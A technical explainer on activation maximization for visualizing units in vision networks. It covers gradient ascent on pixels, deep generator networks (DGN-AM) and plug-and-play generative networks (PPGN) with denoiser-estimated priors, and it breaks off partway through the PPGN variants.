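# Learned generative image priors for activation maximization

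## Activation maximization and the reason for searching through a generator

Activation maximization is a technique for studying what one part of a vision system responds to. The investigator searches for an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, then examines the image for clues. Neuroscientists worked in a similar way long before there were artificial networks to study. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, begins with the experiments of the 1950s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only if the bar had the right position and orientation.

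An artificial vision network computes an answer from the pixel values of an image, for instance which of 1,000 categories the image belongs to. Those categories usually come from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The network is arranged in layers, each made up of many small elements called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights set in training, adds the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which is a function of the input image x and is written a(x).

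A "unit" is whatever an investigator wants to visualize. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one detector repeated at every position in the image), a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of many neurons), a class output, or a recorded site in a living brain. For a class output, the investigator can maximize either the logit, which is the raw value the network computes for that class, or the probability, which the network computes from all the logits. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images from the logits. The easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the class of interest.

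### Gradient ascent on pixels

The simplest search is to go through a collection of photographs and keep the ones that produce the highest activation. But the collection may lack the most informative image, and any photograph contains many things. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed constructing the image instead and named the method activation maximization.

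Their search starts from an image of random pixel values. The network processes it and yields a(x). Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives the training of networks, then computes the gradient ∂a(x)/∂x. This holds one number for each pixel value, and the number tells how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The search moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that its number indicates:

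x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. The update is repeated until the activation nearly stops rising. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. After every step, Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in the data set, so that the search could not succeed just by increasing the pixel values. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes, most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since nothing guarantees that such a function has a single peak. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still starts from the same update rule.

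On networks that classify full-sized photographs, the unconstrained search usually ends in noise. The 2019 survey shows an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees fine coloured static. One reason is the vast number of possible images, a great many of which excite the unit but resemble no photograph. Another is the gradient. Olah and colleagues suspect that layers that shrink the picture by skipping or pooling pixels imprint a checkerboard on it, though they add that the effect is not fully understood. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and +1 at the others. Experiments in *Saliency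 strikes back* (2023) point to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, as a main source. Researchers partly reduce the noise with hand-made measures: they penalize differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), blur the image slightly at every step, or jitter it by a few pixels so that only patterns that survive the shift can grow. Blurring and total variation also suppress real edges. According to the survey, such measures repair only local statistics, so a bell pepper image tends to show scattered pieces of pepper. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that these methods still fail on large modern classifiers.

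### Generators, latent codes and ranges

Blur and jitter encode a few things that researchers know about photographs. A learned prior is a model that gets this knowledge from training on photographs and uses it to favour some images over others during the search. The most direct kind is a generator, a trained network G that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator whose code has 4,096 entries. Its output is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 values, so the codes can produce only a small fraction of the possible images.

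That slice, the set of all images G can produce, is the range of the generator. Even real photographs of the right kind tend to lie somewhat outside it. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) searched for the generator output closest to each test image. The average squared gap per pixel was 0.005 for a generator of handwritten digits and 0.020 for a generator of faces. Their search may have missed closer images, so the true gaps could be smaller, but the measured gap made up most of the error in their reconstructions. A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes the gap as a separate term because no method confined to the range can exactly recover an image that lies far from it. Activation maximization through G therefore can never produce an image outside the range, however strongly the unit would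 respond to it.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is one of two families of generator relevant here. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator, in turn, learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator is used without the discriminator and turns a code into an image in a single pass.

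A diffusion model reaches an image in many small steps. During training, the procedure mixes an image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The time-step t sets the proportions of image and noise. As t increases, the factor ᾱ_t falls from close to 1, where the image is almost clean, to close to 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise in these mixtures. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. A search can use the starting noise as the latent code, but it can also change the denoising steps or the text that describes the desired picture.

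### Moving the search from pixels to codes

With a generator available, the goal of the search stays the same and its variable changes. The pixel method solves

maximize a(x) over images x

and the generator method solves

maximize a(G(z)) over codes z.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and their co-authors called their version of this DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. Each step begins with the current code z, from which the generator draws the image x = G(z). The unit's network processes that image and yields a(x). Backpropagation then follows the same route in reverse. It first produces ∂a(x)/∂x, exactly the gradient that the pixel method uses. The pixel method would now change the image. The generator method instead carries the calculation on, back through the generator to the code:

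z ← z + η (∂G(z)/∂z)ᵀ ∂a(x)/∂x

Both networks stay frozen, and only *z* changes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) gives the same product of two gradients for a class output, but replaces *a* with the logarithm of the class probability.

The generator affects the search through the factor ∂G(z)/∂z, a table with one column for each entry of the code. Each column describes how the whole image would change if that entry rose slightly. To update an entry, the method multiplies its column by the pixel gradient, value by value, and adds up the products. If a column describes a smooth change, such as a pepper turning redder, a checkerboard in the pixel gradient largely cancels out because its alternating signs multiply nearly equal values. The pixels also no longer change independently, so a change in one entry can alter an object's outline, colour and shading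 together, which is hard to achieve one pixel at a time.

This benefit comes from a generator whose codes rarely produce images that look unlike photographs, and a compressed code alone does not guarantee it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualized units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 by optimizing the compressed images on which that model operates. In their calibration runs, the search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel unless it started from a plausible image, probably because these compressed images keep the layout of the original and still have room for noise.

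### The lawn mower and the grass

That protection has a drawback, which an example from the DGN-AM paper illustrates. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a classifier's "lawn mower" output, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the photograph doesn't show whether the unit responds to the grass. They argue that synthesis is more informative because their synthetic lawn mower image contains grass, which they take as a reason to be more confident that the unit has learned to use that context.

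The argument is somewhat convincing for a search over pixels, because the search starts from noise and training photographs influence the image only through the unit's own network. It is weaker for a search through a generator, because the generator was also trained on ImageNet, where lawn mowers presumably stand on lawns. If the codes that produce a mower also produce a lawn, grass will appear even when the unit's gradient on the grass pixels is zero. Grass in the image is therefore not enough to determine whether the unit responds to grass or the generator draws grass wherever it draws mowers.

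Both answers are credible. A "lawn mower" unit that responds to grass would not be unusual, because classifiers do pick up context. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on image backgrounds chose the right one of nine categories about 40 to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". About 15% of the hummingbird pictures in the training set showed a feeder, and about another 15% showed part of one.

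Doubts about the generator are almost as old as the method. Olah and colleagues arranged the available techniques on a spectrum from unconstrained search to real photographs. Learned priors sit close to the photographs, where the images are realistic and the risk of misleading correlations is high. By their account, optimization is useful because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, and a strong prior loses some of that advantage. Fel and colleagues go further and say it is impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. That seems right for a single image but too strong in general, since further experiments can test where a detail came from. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and their co-authors had already tried one such experiment, using classifiers they trained on deliberately altered photographs.

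Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, share the worry about generators, but they also find irrelevant content in ordinary activation maximization, which uses no generator. Grass, for example, should not matter to a unit that detects a bird's beak, but the two appear together in so many photographs that features for both become active together. Their method also works without a generator, adjusting the image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. They weight the activations by relevance to the unit because the reference photographs would otherwise reintroduce the grass.

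People may want these images to look realistic, to activate the unit strongly, or to show correctly what the unit needs, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. Realism is the easiest to recognize, but it can come entirely from the generator. Fel and colleagues therefore excluded learned priors from their benchmark, since methods that use them inevitably do well on a measure of distance from real images because the prior forces the result to look natural. The DGN-AM paper chose its search settings by the quality of the pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

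An image can strongly activate a unit yet explain little about it. The bell pepper static does excite the bell pepper output. In one channel that Szokalski and Modrzejewski examined, images that jumble eyes, paws, feathers and fur produced an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. An image may also activate other units just as strongly. In the 2019 survey's example, images for the "hartebeest" output also tend to excite the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, sometimes more strongly.

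Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the first two aims as a trade-off. They call strong activation "faithfulness" and closeness to natural images "interpretability", and observe that pursuing only faithfulness leads towards noise, while pursuing only interpretability yields generic pictures unrelated to the unit. Neither term covers the third aim. A sharp picture of a mower on a lawn could do well on both whether or not the unit responds to grass. Finding out requires removing the grass, keeping the mower, and measuring the activation again.

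## Deep generator networks: optimizing a code that is decoded into an image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) developed the generator that produced the lawn mower image to study how much information about a photograph a classifier retains, in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. As the photograph passes through the classifier's layers, it becomes a list of activations and loses much of its detail. If a second network can learn to reconstruct the photograph from this list, then whatever it gets right was either still in the list or easy to guess for a network that has seen many photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used these published networks as priors for activation maximization. The resulting method, DGN-AM, produced the most realistic images that the technique had yielded by 2016. For artificial networks it is now mainly of historical interest, although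 many later methods keep its basic loop.

### Training a network to invert CaffeNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox made a first attempt a year earlier, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015). They trained that generator only to match the pixels of the original photograph. It recovered the colours and rough positions of objects even from the classifier's last layer, but the pictures were blurry. The blur comes from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If the activations encode that there was grass but not where each blade stood, the picture with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the possible lawns, a green smear. Similarly, if the original is a black-and-white zebra pattern, a plain grey picture has half the Euclidean error of the correct pattern shifted by one stripe.

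The 2016 procedure uses four networks. The encoder E is CaffeNet up to a chosen layer, which is fc6 for the generator that became standard. Fc6 is the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers, and each of its neurons receives input from the whole image. E maps a photograph x to a code z = E(x) with 4,096 entries, none of them negative because the layer's nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero.

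The generator G maps the code back to an image. It passes the code through three fully connected layers, reshapes the result into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, and enlarges this grid through nine convolutional layers into a full-sized colour image. The comparator C is also CaffeNet, but only up to pool5, the layer just below fc6, which still keeps a coarse map of where things are. The discriminator D is trained to distinguish G's images from photographs, as in any GAN. Only G and D are trained, while E and C stay frozen.

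For each training photograph, G tries to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_img · ‖G(z) − x‖² + λ_feat · ‖C(G(z)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv · log D(G(z))

The first term compares the generated picture with the photograph pixel by pixel. The second compares the comparator's activations for the two, so a slightly misplaced blade of grass adds little to the loss, while a missing texture adds a lot. The third term decreases as D(G(z)), the probability that the discriminator assigns to the generated picture being real, increases. The discriminator has its own loss, −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))), which is small when it assigns a high probability to the photograph and a low one to the generated picture. Training ran for 500,000 to 1,000,000 updates on batches of 64 ImageNet photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox paused the discriminator's training whenever it became too strong relative to the generator.

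They also tried removing losses. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurry again. Adding only the discriminator made the images sharp, but the objects were no longer the ones in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly matches the blurry one satisfies both losses. Without the discriminator, the images were noisy, since many unnatural images produce the same activations as a given photograph. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated this test for PPGN, the successor to DGN-AM, they got blur instead of noise, so the effect of removing the discriminator seems to depend on which other losses remain. The pixel loss mattered least. Without it, the method still worked well, apart from flaws at the image borders and less stable training.

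Compared with training on pixels alone, the full loss makes the generator worse at copying a photograph's pixels but better at producing an image with similar CaffeNet features. Dosovitskiy and Brox scaled the errors so that 100% is the average distance between two unrelated test photographs. For codes from fc6, training on pixels alone left an error of 46% in the pixels and 79% in the features. The full loss, with the comparator at pool5, raised the pixel error to 55% and cut the feature error to 48%. In the PPGN experiments, matching activations at pool5 gave better pictures than matching them at fc6, probably because fc6 activations are less sensitive to errors in fine detail.

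Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted the discriminator to check that local statistics look natural, so after its convolutional layers it averages over all positions in the image. This leaves it little ability to detect convincing fur or feathers in the wrong place. The other two losses do penalize wrong arrangements, but only during training, when there is a real photograph to compare with.

### A generator without a distribution over codes

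Nguyen and colleagues describe these networks as "close to, but not true, generative models". In an ordinary GAN, training draws each code from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian, so a new code drawn from that distribution should produce a plausible picture. Here, every training code came from passing a photograph through CaffeNet. These codes occupy an irregular part of the space of 4,096 numbers, and none of the three losses forces them to follow a known distribution. The network therefore provides no way to sample a new code or to calculate how probable a given code or picture is.

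It also produces exactly one picture for each code. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise as an input, so that one set of activations could yield several reconstructions. They concluded that this would not work, because the training data contain only one photograph per code and no loss rewards variety. They also trained a related model, a variational autoencoder, which can produce new pictures from random codes because its training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian. DGN-AM uses the inverting networks instead.

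The lack of a sampling recipe matters little for activation maximization, because the search finds the code. The problem is that nothing in the generator keeps the search near the codes that photographs produce. Some neuroscientists regard this as an advantage. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which used the fc6 generator to study recorded cortical sites, this generator is more expressive than a conventional GAN because codes outside its training can produce pictures that resemble no particular object and can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in many ways. If a recorded site responds to a curved edge and not to any whole object, such a generator may be able to isolate the edge.

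### The DGN-AM search

The search starts from a random code and repeats the update described earlier, with two restraints on the code. The first is a penalty on its length, so the search solves

maximize a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ over codes z, with λ = 0.005

The second is clipping, which keeps each of the code's 4,096 entries between 0 and 3σ during the search. Here σ is the entry's standard deviation, measured over the codes that the encoder produces for ImageNet's validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because real fc6 codes are never negative. The upper limit stops the search from pushing an entry far beyond the values that photographs produce. Nguyen and colleagues call clipping a primitive prior on the codes and report that it improved the pictures substantially.

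Both restraints are crude. In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues show that the penalty amounts to assuming that codes follow a Gaussian centred at zero. Each step shrinks the code slightly before adding the gradient:

z ← (1 − λ) z + ε ∂ log p(c | G(z))/∂z

Here p(c | G(z)) is the classifier's probability for the chosen class c, and ε is a step size. Codes that can never be negative do not follow such a Gaussian, so it only roughly approximates their real distribution. Clipping treats each entry separately, so it rules out extreme values but allows combinations of moderate values that no photograph would produce. PPGN replaced these hand-made rules with a learned prior over codes, partly because DGN-AM's images for a single unit tended to look alike.

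That left λ, the number of steps and the step size to choose. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations and kept those that gave the best-looking pictures, because they wanted images people can interpret and activation was no guide to that. This is understandable, but it means the method only loosely maximizes activation. The chosen settings include a small number of steps and a shrinking step size, so the search stops where the pictures tended to look good, and the activation there may be far below the highest that G can reach. A good-looking DGN-AM picture therefore shows that the unit responds to it strongly, but other images the generator could produce may activate the unit more.

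A generator trained on ImageNet might also reproduce its training images. To check, they compared sample pictures for output units with the nearest training photograph of the same class, measured by pixel distance and by distance in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying. The method can also produce images of things that ImageNet is unlikely to contain. When they searched for pictures that activate two output units at once, they got a brambling (a kind of finch) with a gazelle's horns, and an apron with a brambling printed on it. This required an extra penalty on the difference between the two activations, because otherwise the search activated only the unit that was easier to excite.

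### Which layer should supply the code

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained generators for several layers of CaffeNet, and Nguyen and colleagues compared four of them, which invert layers 3, 5, 6 and 7. They ran a separate random search for good settings for each generator and visualized units in CaffeNet itself. Codes from the convolutional layers, 3 and 5, typically produced pictures with the same fragments repeated across them. Codes from the fully connected layers, 6 and 7, produced much more coherent objects, and layer 6 (fc6) gave the best pictures.

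The ranking is the reverse of the one for reconstruction, where lower layers do better because they keep more of the photograph. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's measurements, the pixel error rises from 43% at layer 5 to 55% at fc6 and 61% at layer 7. In reconstruction, however, the whole code comes from a real photograph, so its entries are already consistent with one another, whereas activation maximization has to build the code from scratch.

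Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is harder at a convolutional layer because each entry describes only a small patch of the picture. The search has to adjust the patches independently, so nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. If a patch of robin breast excites the unit, the search can put one in every part of the picture. An fc6 entry depends on the entire image and can reflect the number, size and position of objects, so changing it moves all the pixels towards the same layout. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that good convolutional codes are harder to find because they have many more entries. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Neither explains why fc6 did better than layer 7. Layer 7 may have discarded too much of the picture, as its larger pixel error would suggest.

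Nguyen and colleagues took their coherent pictures as evidence that even a classifier's last layer captures global structure. Earlier researchers had suspected that classifiers learn only telltale parts, such as the shiny green skin of a pepper, and ignore the shape of the whole object. But in this comparison, the same output units of the same classifier gave repeated fragments with one generator and whole objects with another, so coherence depends at least partly on the generator. A coherent picture is therefore weak evidence on its own that the unit needs a coherent object. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence by training classifiers on scrambled, recoloured or blurred photographs. With these classifiers, the same generator produced pictures that were scrambled, recoloured or blurred to match.

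### Networks the generator was not trained on

Training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator trained for CaffeNet's fc6 layer would also work for other networks.

| Network visualized | Architecture | Training data | Quality of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | the encoder itself | ImageNet | best |
| AlexNet for places | nearly the same | 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of place | good |
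| Video-action network | heavily modified | 13,320 videos of 101 human actions | recognizable, less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | different, 22 layers | ImageNet | weaker |
| ResNet-50 | very different, 50 layers | ImageNet | weaker still |

With the places network, the generator can draw scenes for which ImageNet has no category. In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues mention ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, and suggest that fc6 codes are general enough to cover natural images. The video-action network, which classifies single frames, yields duller pictures, possibly because its architecture was altered or because ImageNet mostly shows objects while the videos show people doing things.

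Nguyen and colleagues also synthesized 160-frame clips for the output units of a second video network, which takes a sequence of frames as input. Successive frames in these clips did not follow on from one another. Shuffling the frames of real videos hardly changed the network's classifications, so the disconnected frames reflected a network that was insensitive to frame order rather than a defect of the method.

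Nguyen and colleagues also applied the generator to networks that had learned poorly. Two copies of CaffeNet, trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet until they had memorized their training images, classified 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the normal version. Their pictures were recognizable but worse. In a copy visualized throughout its training, pictures for the "swimming trunks" output first showed people against a blue ocean, and showed the garment itself only after around 300,000 updates. The generator was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier. This is better evidence than the lawn mower example that DGN-AM can reveal a unit's reliance on context, though it doesn't show that the early unit depended on the ocean.

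Hidden units were a harder test for DGN-AM because many of them respond to corners, textures or parts of objects, while the generator was trained on full photographs. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with an older method that starts from an average of real photographs and penalizes total variation. For units in all eight layers of CaffeNet, the two methods often showed the same feature, but DGN-AM's images had more realistic colours and textures. For the network trained on places, they also compared their images with regions of real photographs that earlier researchers had identified by covering one patch at a time and noting when the activation fell. The images and the regions generally led to the same description of a unit. For one unit whose regions people had labelled as TV screens, the images suggested that it also responded to people on the screen.

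Faces were the exception, because DGN-AM drew those of people and animals poorly, and the older method did better on several such units. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why. A shortage of training examples may explain the human faces, since the PPGN paper notes that "people" is not a category in the generator's training set, but it can't explain the animal faces, because ImageNet has a great many animals. A face depends on the exact arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, which fc6 codes preserve only roughly and which a discriminator that averages over positions would seldom enforce. Anyone who judged these units by the DGN-AM pictures alone could have missed that they detect faces.

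### Why the encoder's own network gives the best pictures

The fact that the pictures were best for CaffeNet itself offers limited reassurance, because CaffeNet is the network under study and also supplies both the codes and the comparator that judges the pictures during training. The activation of one of its output units is a(x) = f(E(x)), where f stands for the layers above fc6. During the search the image is G(z), so the activation is f(E(G(z))). If G were a perfect inverse, E(G(z)) would equal z, and the search would reduce to finding the fc6 code that the upper layers respond to most strongly. The generator would only illustrate that code. The real generator is a rough inverse, with a feature error of 48%. Still, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that encoding and regenerating a picture several times changed it little, so the approximation is partly justified for codes near those of photographs.

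No such shortcut exists for ResNet-50. Its units depend on its own features, while the code holds only the information CaffeNet keeps at fc6. If ResNet-50 uses a property that CaffeNet discards, no entry of the code controls that property directly, and the generator will tend to fill in whatever usually accompanies the rest of the picture. This would help explain the weaker results, but it can't explain them fully, because the network for places also has its own weights and its pictures were good.

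Nguyen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that gradients deteriorate as they pass through many layers. CaffeNet has 8 layers, GoogLeNet has 22 and ResNet-50 has 50, so in this experiment the deeper networks are also less similar to the encoder. Training a generator to invert ResNet-50 and using it to visualize ResNet-50 would help separate the two explanations. If the pictures improved markedly, the poor match between encoder and network would be the more likely cause.

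Either way, the result limits how well the method can compare networks. If DGN-AM produced a crisp pepper for CaffeNet and a muddled one for ResNet-50, that would not show that CaffeNet represents peppers more clearly, particularly as ResNet-50 is a much better classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an open problem in their 2019 survey, because a prior may favour one network or data set over another, and networks of different depth often need different search settings to give good results. Comparing units within a single network is safer, since the generator, encoder and settings stay the same, although the faces show that the method still works less well for some kinds of unit.

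### Successors and present use

Researchers studying artificial networks now have much stronger generators. Photorealistic GANs such as BigGAN came first, and recent work mostly uses diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues use a feature's activation to guide the denoising steps, and apply this to DINOv3, a recent vision model. They also list two methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that steer a diffusion model through its text prompt. Szokalski and Modrzejewski search over compressed images, which is closer to DGN-AM. They start from an image that the diffusion model generated while they were amplifying the feature being studied.

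The old generators are still used in neuroscience, under the name DeePSim. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the fc6 generator alongside BigGAN in experiments where monkey neurons' responses guide the search. The fc6 generator's pictures look more like textures than photographs, and few contain whole objects, but it reproduces arbitrary photographs more faithfully than BigGAN does. When Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on units of artificial networks, searches through DeePSim reached higher activations than those through BigGAN at every layer they tested, including the final layer, which classifies objects.

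## Plug-and-play generative networks: adding a learned prior over codes

DGN-AM tends to produce the same picture wherever its search starts. For a classifier's "cardoon" unit, Nguyen and colleagues kept getting a close-up of a single plant against a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles. ImageNet's photographs of cardoons vary much more than this. The synthetic pictures resemble the nine training photographs that activate the unit most. Someone who saw only these pictures might conclude that the unit responds only to close-ups or green backgrounds, when it may just respond to them a little more strongly than to other pictures. Nguyen and colleagues developed the plug-and-play generative network (PPGN) to address this problem. It adds a learned prior over codes and replaces the search for a single maximum with a procedure intended to produce varied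 samples.

### From climbing to sampling

For a fixed class c, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an image x among images of that class:

p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image among images in general, and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. The factor p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it can be ignored. Statisticians call such a formula a product of experts. Each factor imposes a soft constraint, and an image scores well only if neither factor is very small. The bell pepper static has a high p(c|x) but a tiny p(x). An ordinary photograph of a dog has a reasonably high p(x), but its p(c|x) for bell pepper is close to zero.

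DGN-AM searches for the peak of a product like this one, but the peak of a distribution can be unlike typical samples from it. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to regularized activation maximization in general. For example, if 4,096 numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the most probable vector is all zeros, yet nearly every draw has a Euclidean length close to 64. Sampling images from p(x|c) would avoid this problem and also give variety.

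Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do this through a long series of small random changes. The simplest version, Metropolis-Hastings, proposes a random change and sometimes rejects it if it makes the image less probable. This is slow because the proposals are blind, and it requires the value of p(x), which is out of reach for photographs. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm adds a push towards more probable images to each random step:

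x ← x + (σ²/2) ∂log p(x)/∂x + N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This algorithm also has a step that accepts or rejects each change, but rejections become rare as the steps shrink, so Nguyen and colleagues leave it out. Without it, the sampler needs only the gradient of log p(x), known as the score.

To sample from p(x|c), the method applies this rule to the product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and log p(c) drops out because it has no gradient with respect to the image. Giving each remaining part its own multiplier yields the PPGN update:

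x ← x + ε1 ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε2 ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + N(0, ε3²)

The ε1 term moves the image towards a generic picture that could come from any class. The ε2 term moves it towards images that activate the unit more strongly, and the ε3 term adds noise to keep the search from converging. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues swap ε1 and ε2, so ε1 multiplies the unit's gradient.

A true Langevin sampler for p(x|c) would set ε1 = ε2 = ε3²/2. For other values and small steps, the same theory gives samples from a distorted distribution, proportional to

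p(x)^(2ε1/ε3²) · p(c|x)^(2ε2/ε3²)

Very little noise therefore means very large exponents, which concentrate the distribution at its peaks. Nguyen and colleagues separated the multipliers mainly because this gave a better balance of quality and variety. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent adds its own noise, which would make the relation between step size and added noise less strict. PPGN has no obvious source of such noise, because the networks are frozen and the gradient comes from a single image.

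Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three numbers. The unconstrained pixel search uses (ε1, ε2, ε3) = (0, 1, 0), which treats all images as equally probable. Methods that shrink the pixel values slightly at each step use (λ, 1, 0), with a Gaussian centred at zero as p(x). Blur and total variation are other rough approximations of p(x), again without noise. DGN-AM also uses (λ, 1, 0), but with codes in place of pixels. When ε3 is zero, the result can vary only with the starting point, and different starting points often lead to the same peak.

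The derivation also bears on what the search should maximize. Olah and colleagues had found that logits gave better images than probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so it nearly vanishes when the search starts from an image to which the classifier assigns a very low probability for the class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this, rather than the influence of the other classes, caused the earlier poor results. The gradient of the log probability lacks this factor, and they found that maximizing the log probability worked well. The search can still raise the log probability by suppressing other classes, which is useful for learning what separates a hartebeest from an impala but less useful for learning everything that excites the hartebeest unit.

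### Getting the score from a denoiser

PPGN estimates the score with a denoising autoencoder. This is a network R that receives training examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and learns to return the clean examples with the smallest squared error. Many clean examples could have led to the same noisy one, so the best possible output is their average, weighted by how likely each is. If the data are denser on one side of the noisy point, the average lies on that side, and the difference R(x) − x points towards it. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that with enough capacity and enough examples

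∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

and that the error of this approximation vanishes as σ approaches 0.

The formula is easy to check in one dimension. Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1). The logarithm of this density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the true score is −x. Once noise of variance σ² is added, only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the total variance comes from the data, and the best estimate of the clean number is x/(1 + σ²). The formula then gives

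(x/(1 + σ²) − x)/σ² = −x/(1 + σ²)

At x = 2 with σ = 1, the denoiser returns 1 and the formula gives −1, half the true score of −2. With σ = 0.1, the denoiser returns about 1.98 and the formula gives about −1.98. As σ shrinks, the result tends to −x.

The value for large σ is wrong as the score of N(0, 1) but exact for a wider distribution. Numbers from N(0, 1) with the noise added follow N(0, 1 + σ²), whose score is −x/(1 + σ²). *Learning Generative Models using Denoising Density Estimators* (2020) shows more generally that, at any noise level, the best denoiser gives the exact score of the data distribution after the noise has smoothed it. A denoiser trained with heavy noise therefore provides a blurred version of the prior. One trained with slight noise provides a sharper version, but it has seen only examples very close to the data.

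### The variants

Nguyen and colleagues compared five versions of the search, including their own rerun of DGN-AM. They judged the pictures by eye and also looked at mixing, which is how quickly a chain of steps moves to a different picture.

| Version | Searches over | Source of the prior term | ε1, ε2, ε3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | pixels | denoiser for images | 1, 10⁵, 25.6 | blurs, hardly mixes |
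| DGN-AM (rerun) | codes | none | 0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | good pictures, hardly mixes |
| PPGN-h | codes | denoiser for codes | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵ | much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | codes | generator and encoder, trained with noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, training noise | better pictures, mixes fastest |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | codes | generator and encoder, trained without noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | best pictures, mixes slightly more slowly |

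PPGN-x applies the update directly to pixels, using a small convolutional denoiser trained on ImageNet photographs. Its images grew blurrier as the chain went on and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, later gave reasons to expect both problems. A network that learns the score has few training examples where data are scarce, so its estimates there are unreliable, and a search that starts from noise begins in such a region. Langevin chains also take very long to cross a sparse region between two clusters. In a test where one cluster held a fifth of the data and another held the rest, the chain got the proportions wrong even with the exact score.

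The other versions search over codes. The rerun of DGN-AM uses a constant step size so that the chain can continue indefinitely, and it omits the penalty on the code's length. Its images were slightly worse than the originals, for which Nguyen and colleagues had tuned the settings, and the chain kept returning the same image.

PPGN-h gives DGN-AM a learned prior. Its update is

z ← z + ε1 (R(z) − z) + ε2 ∂log p(c|G(z))/∂z + N(0, ε3²)

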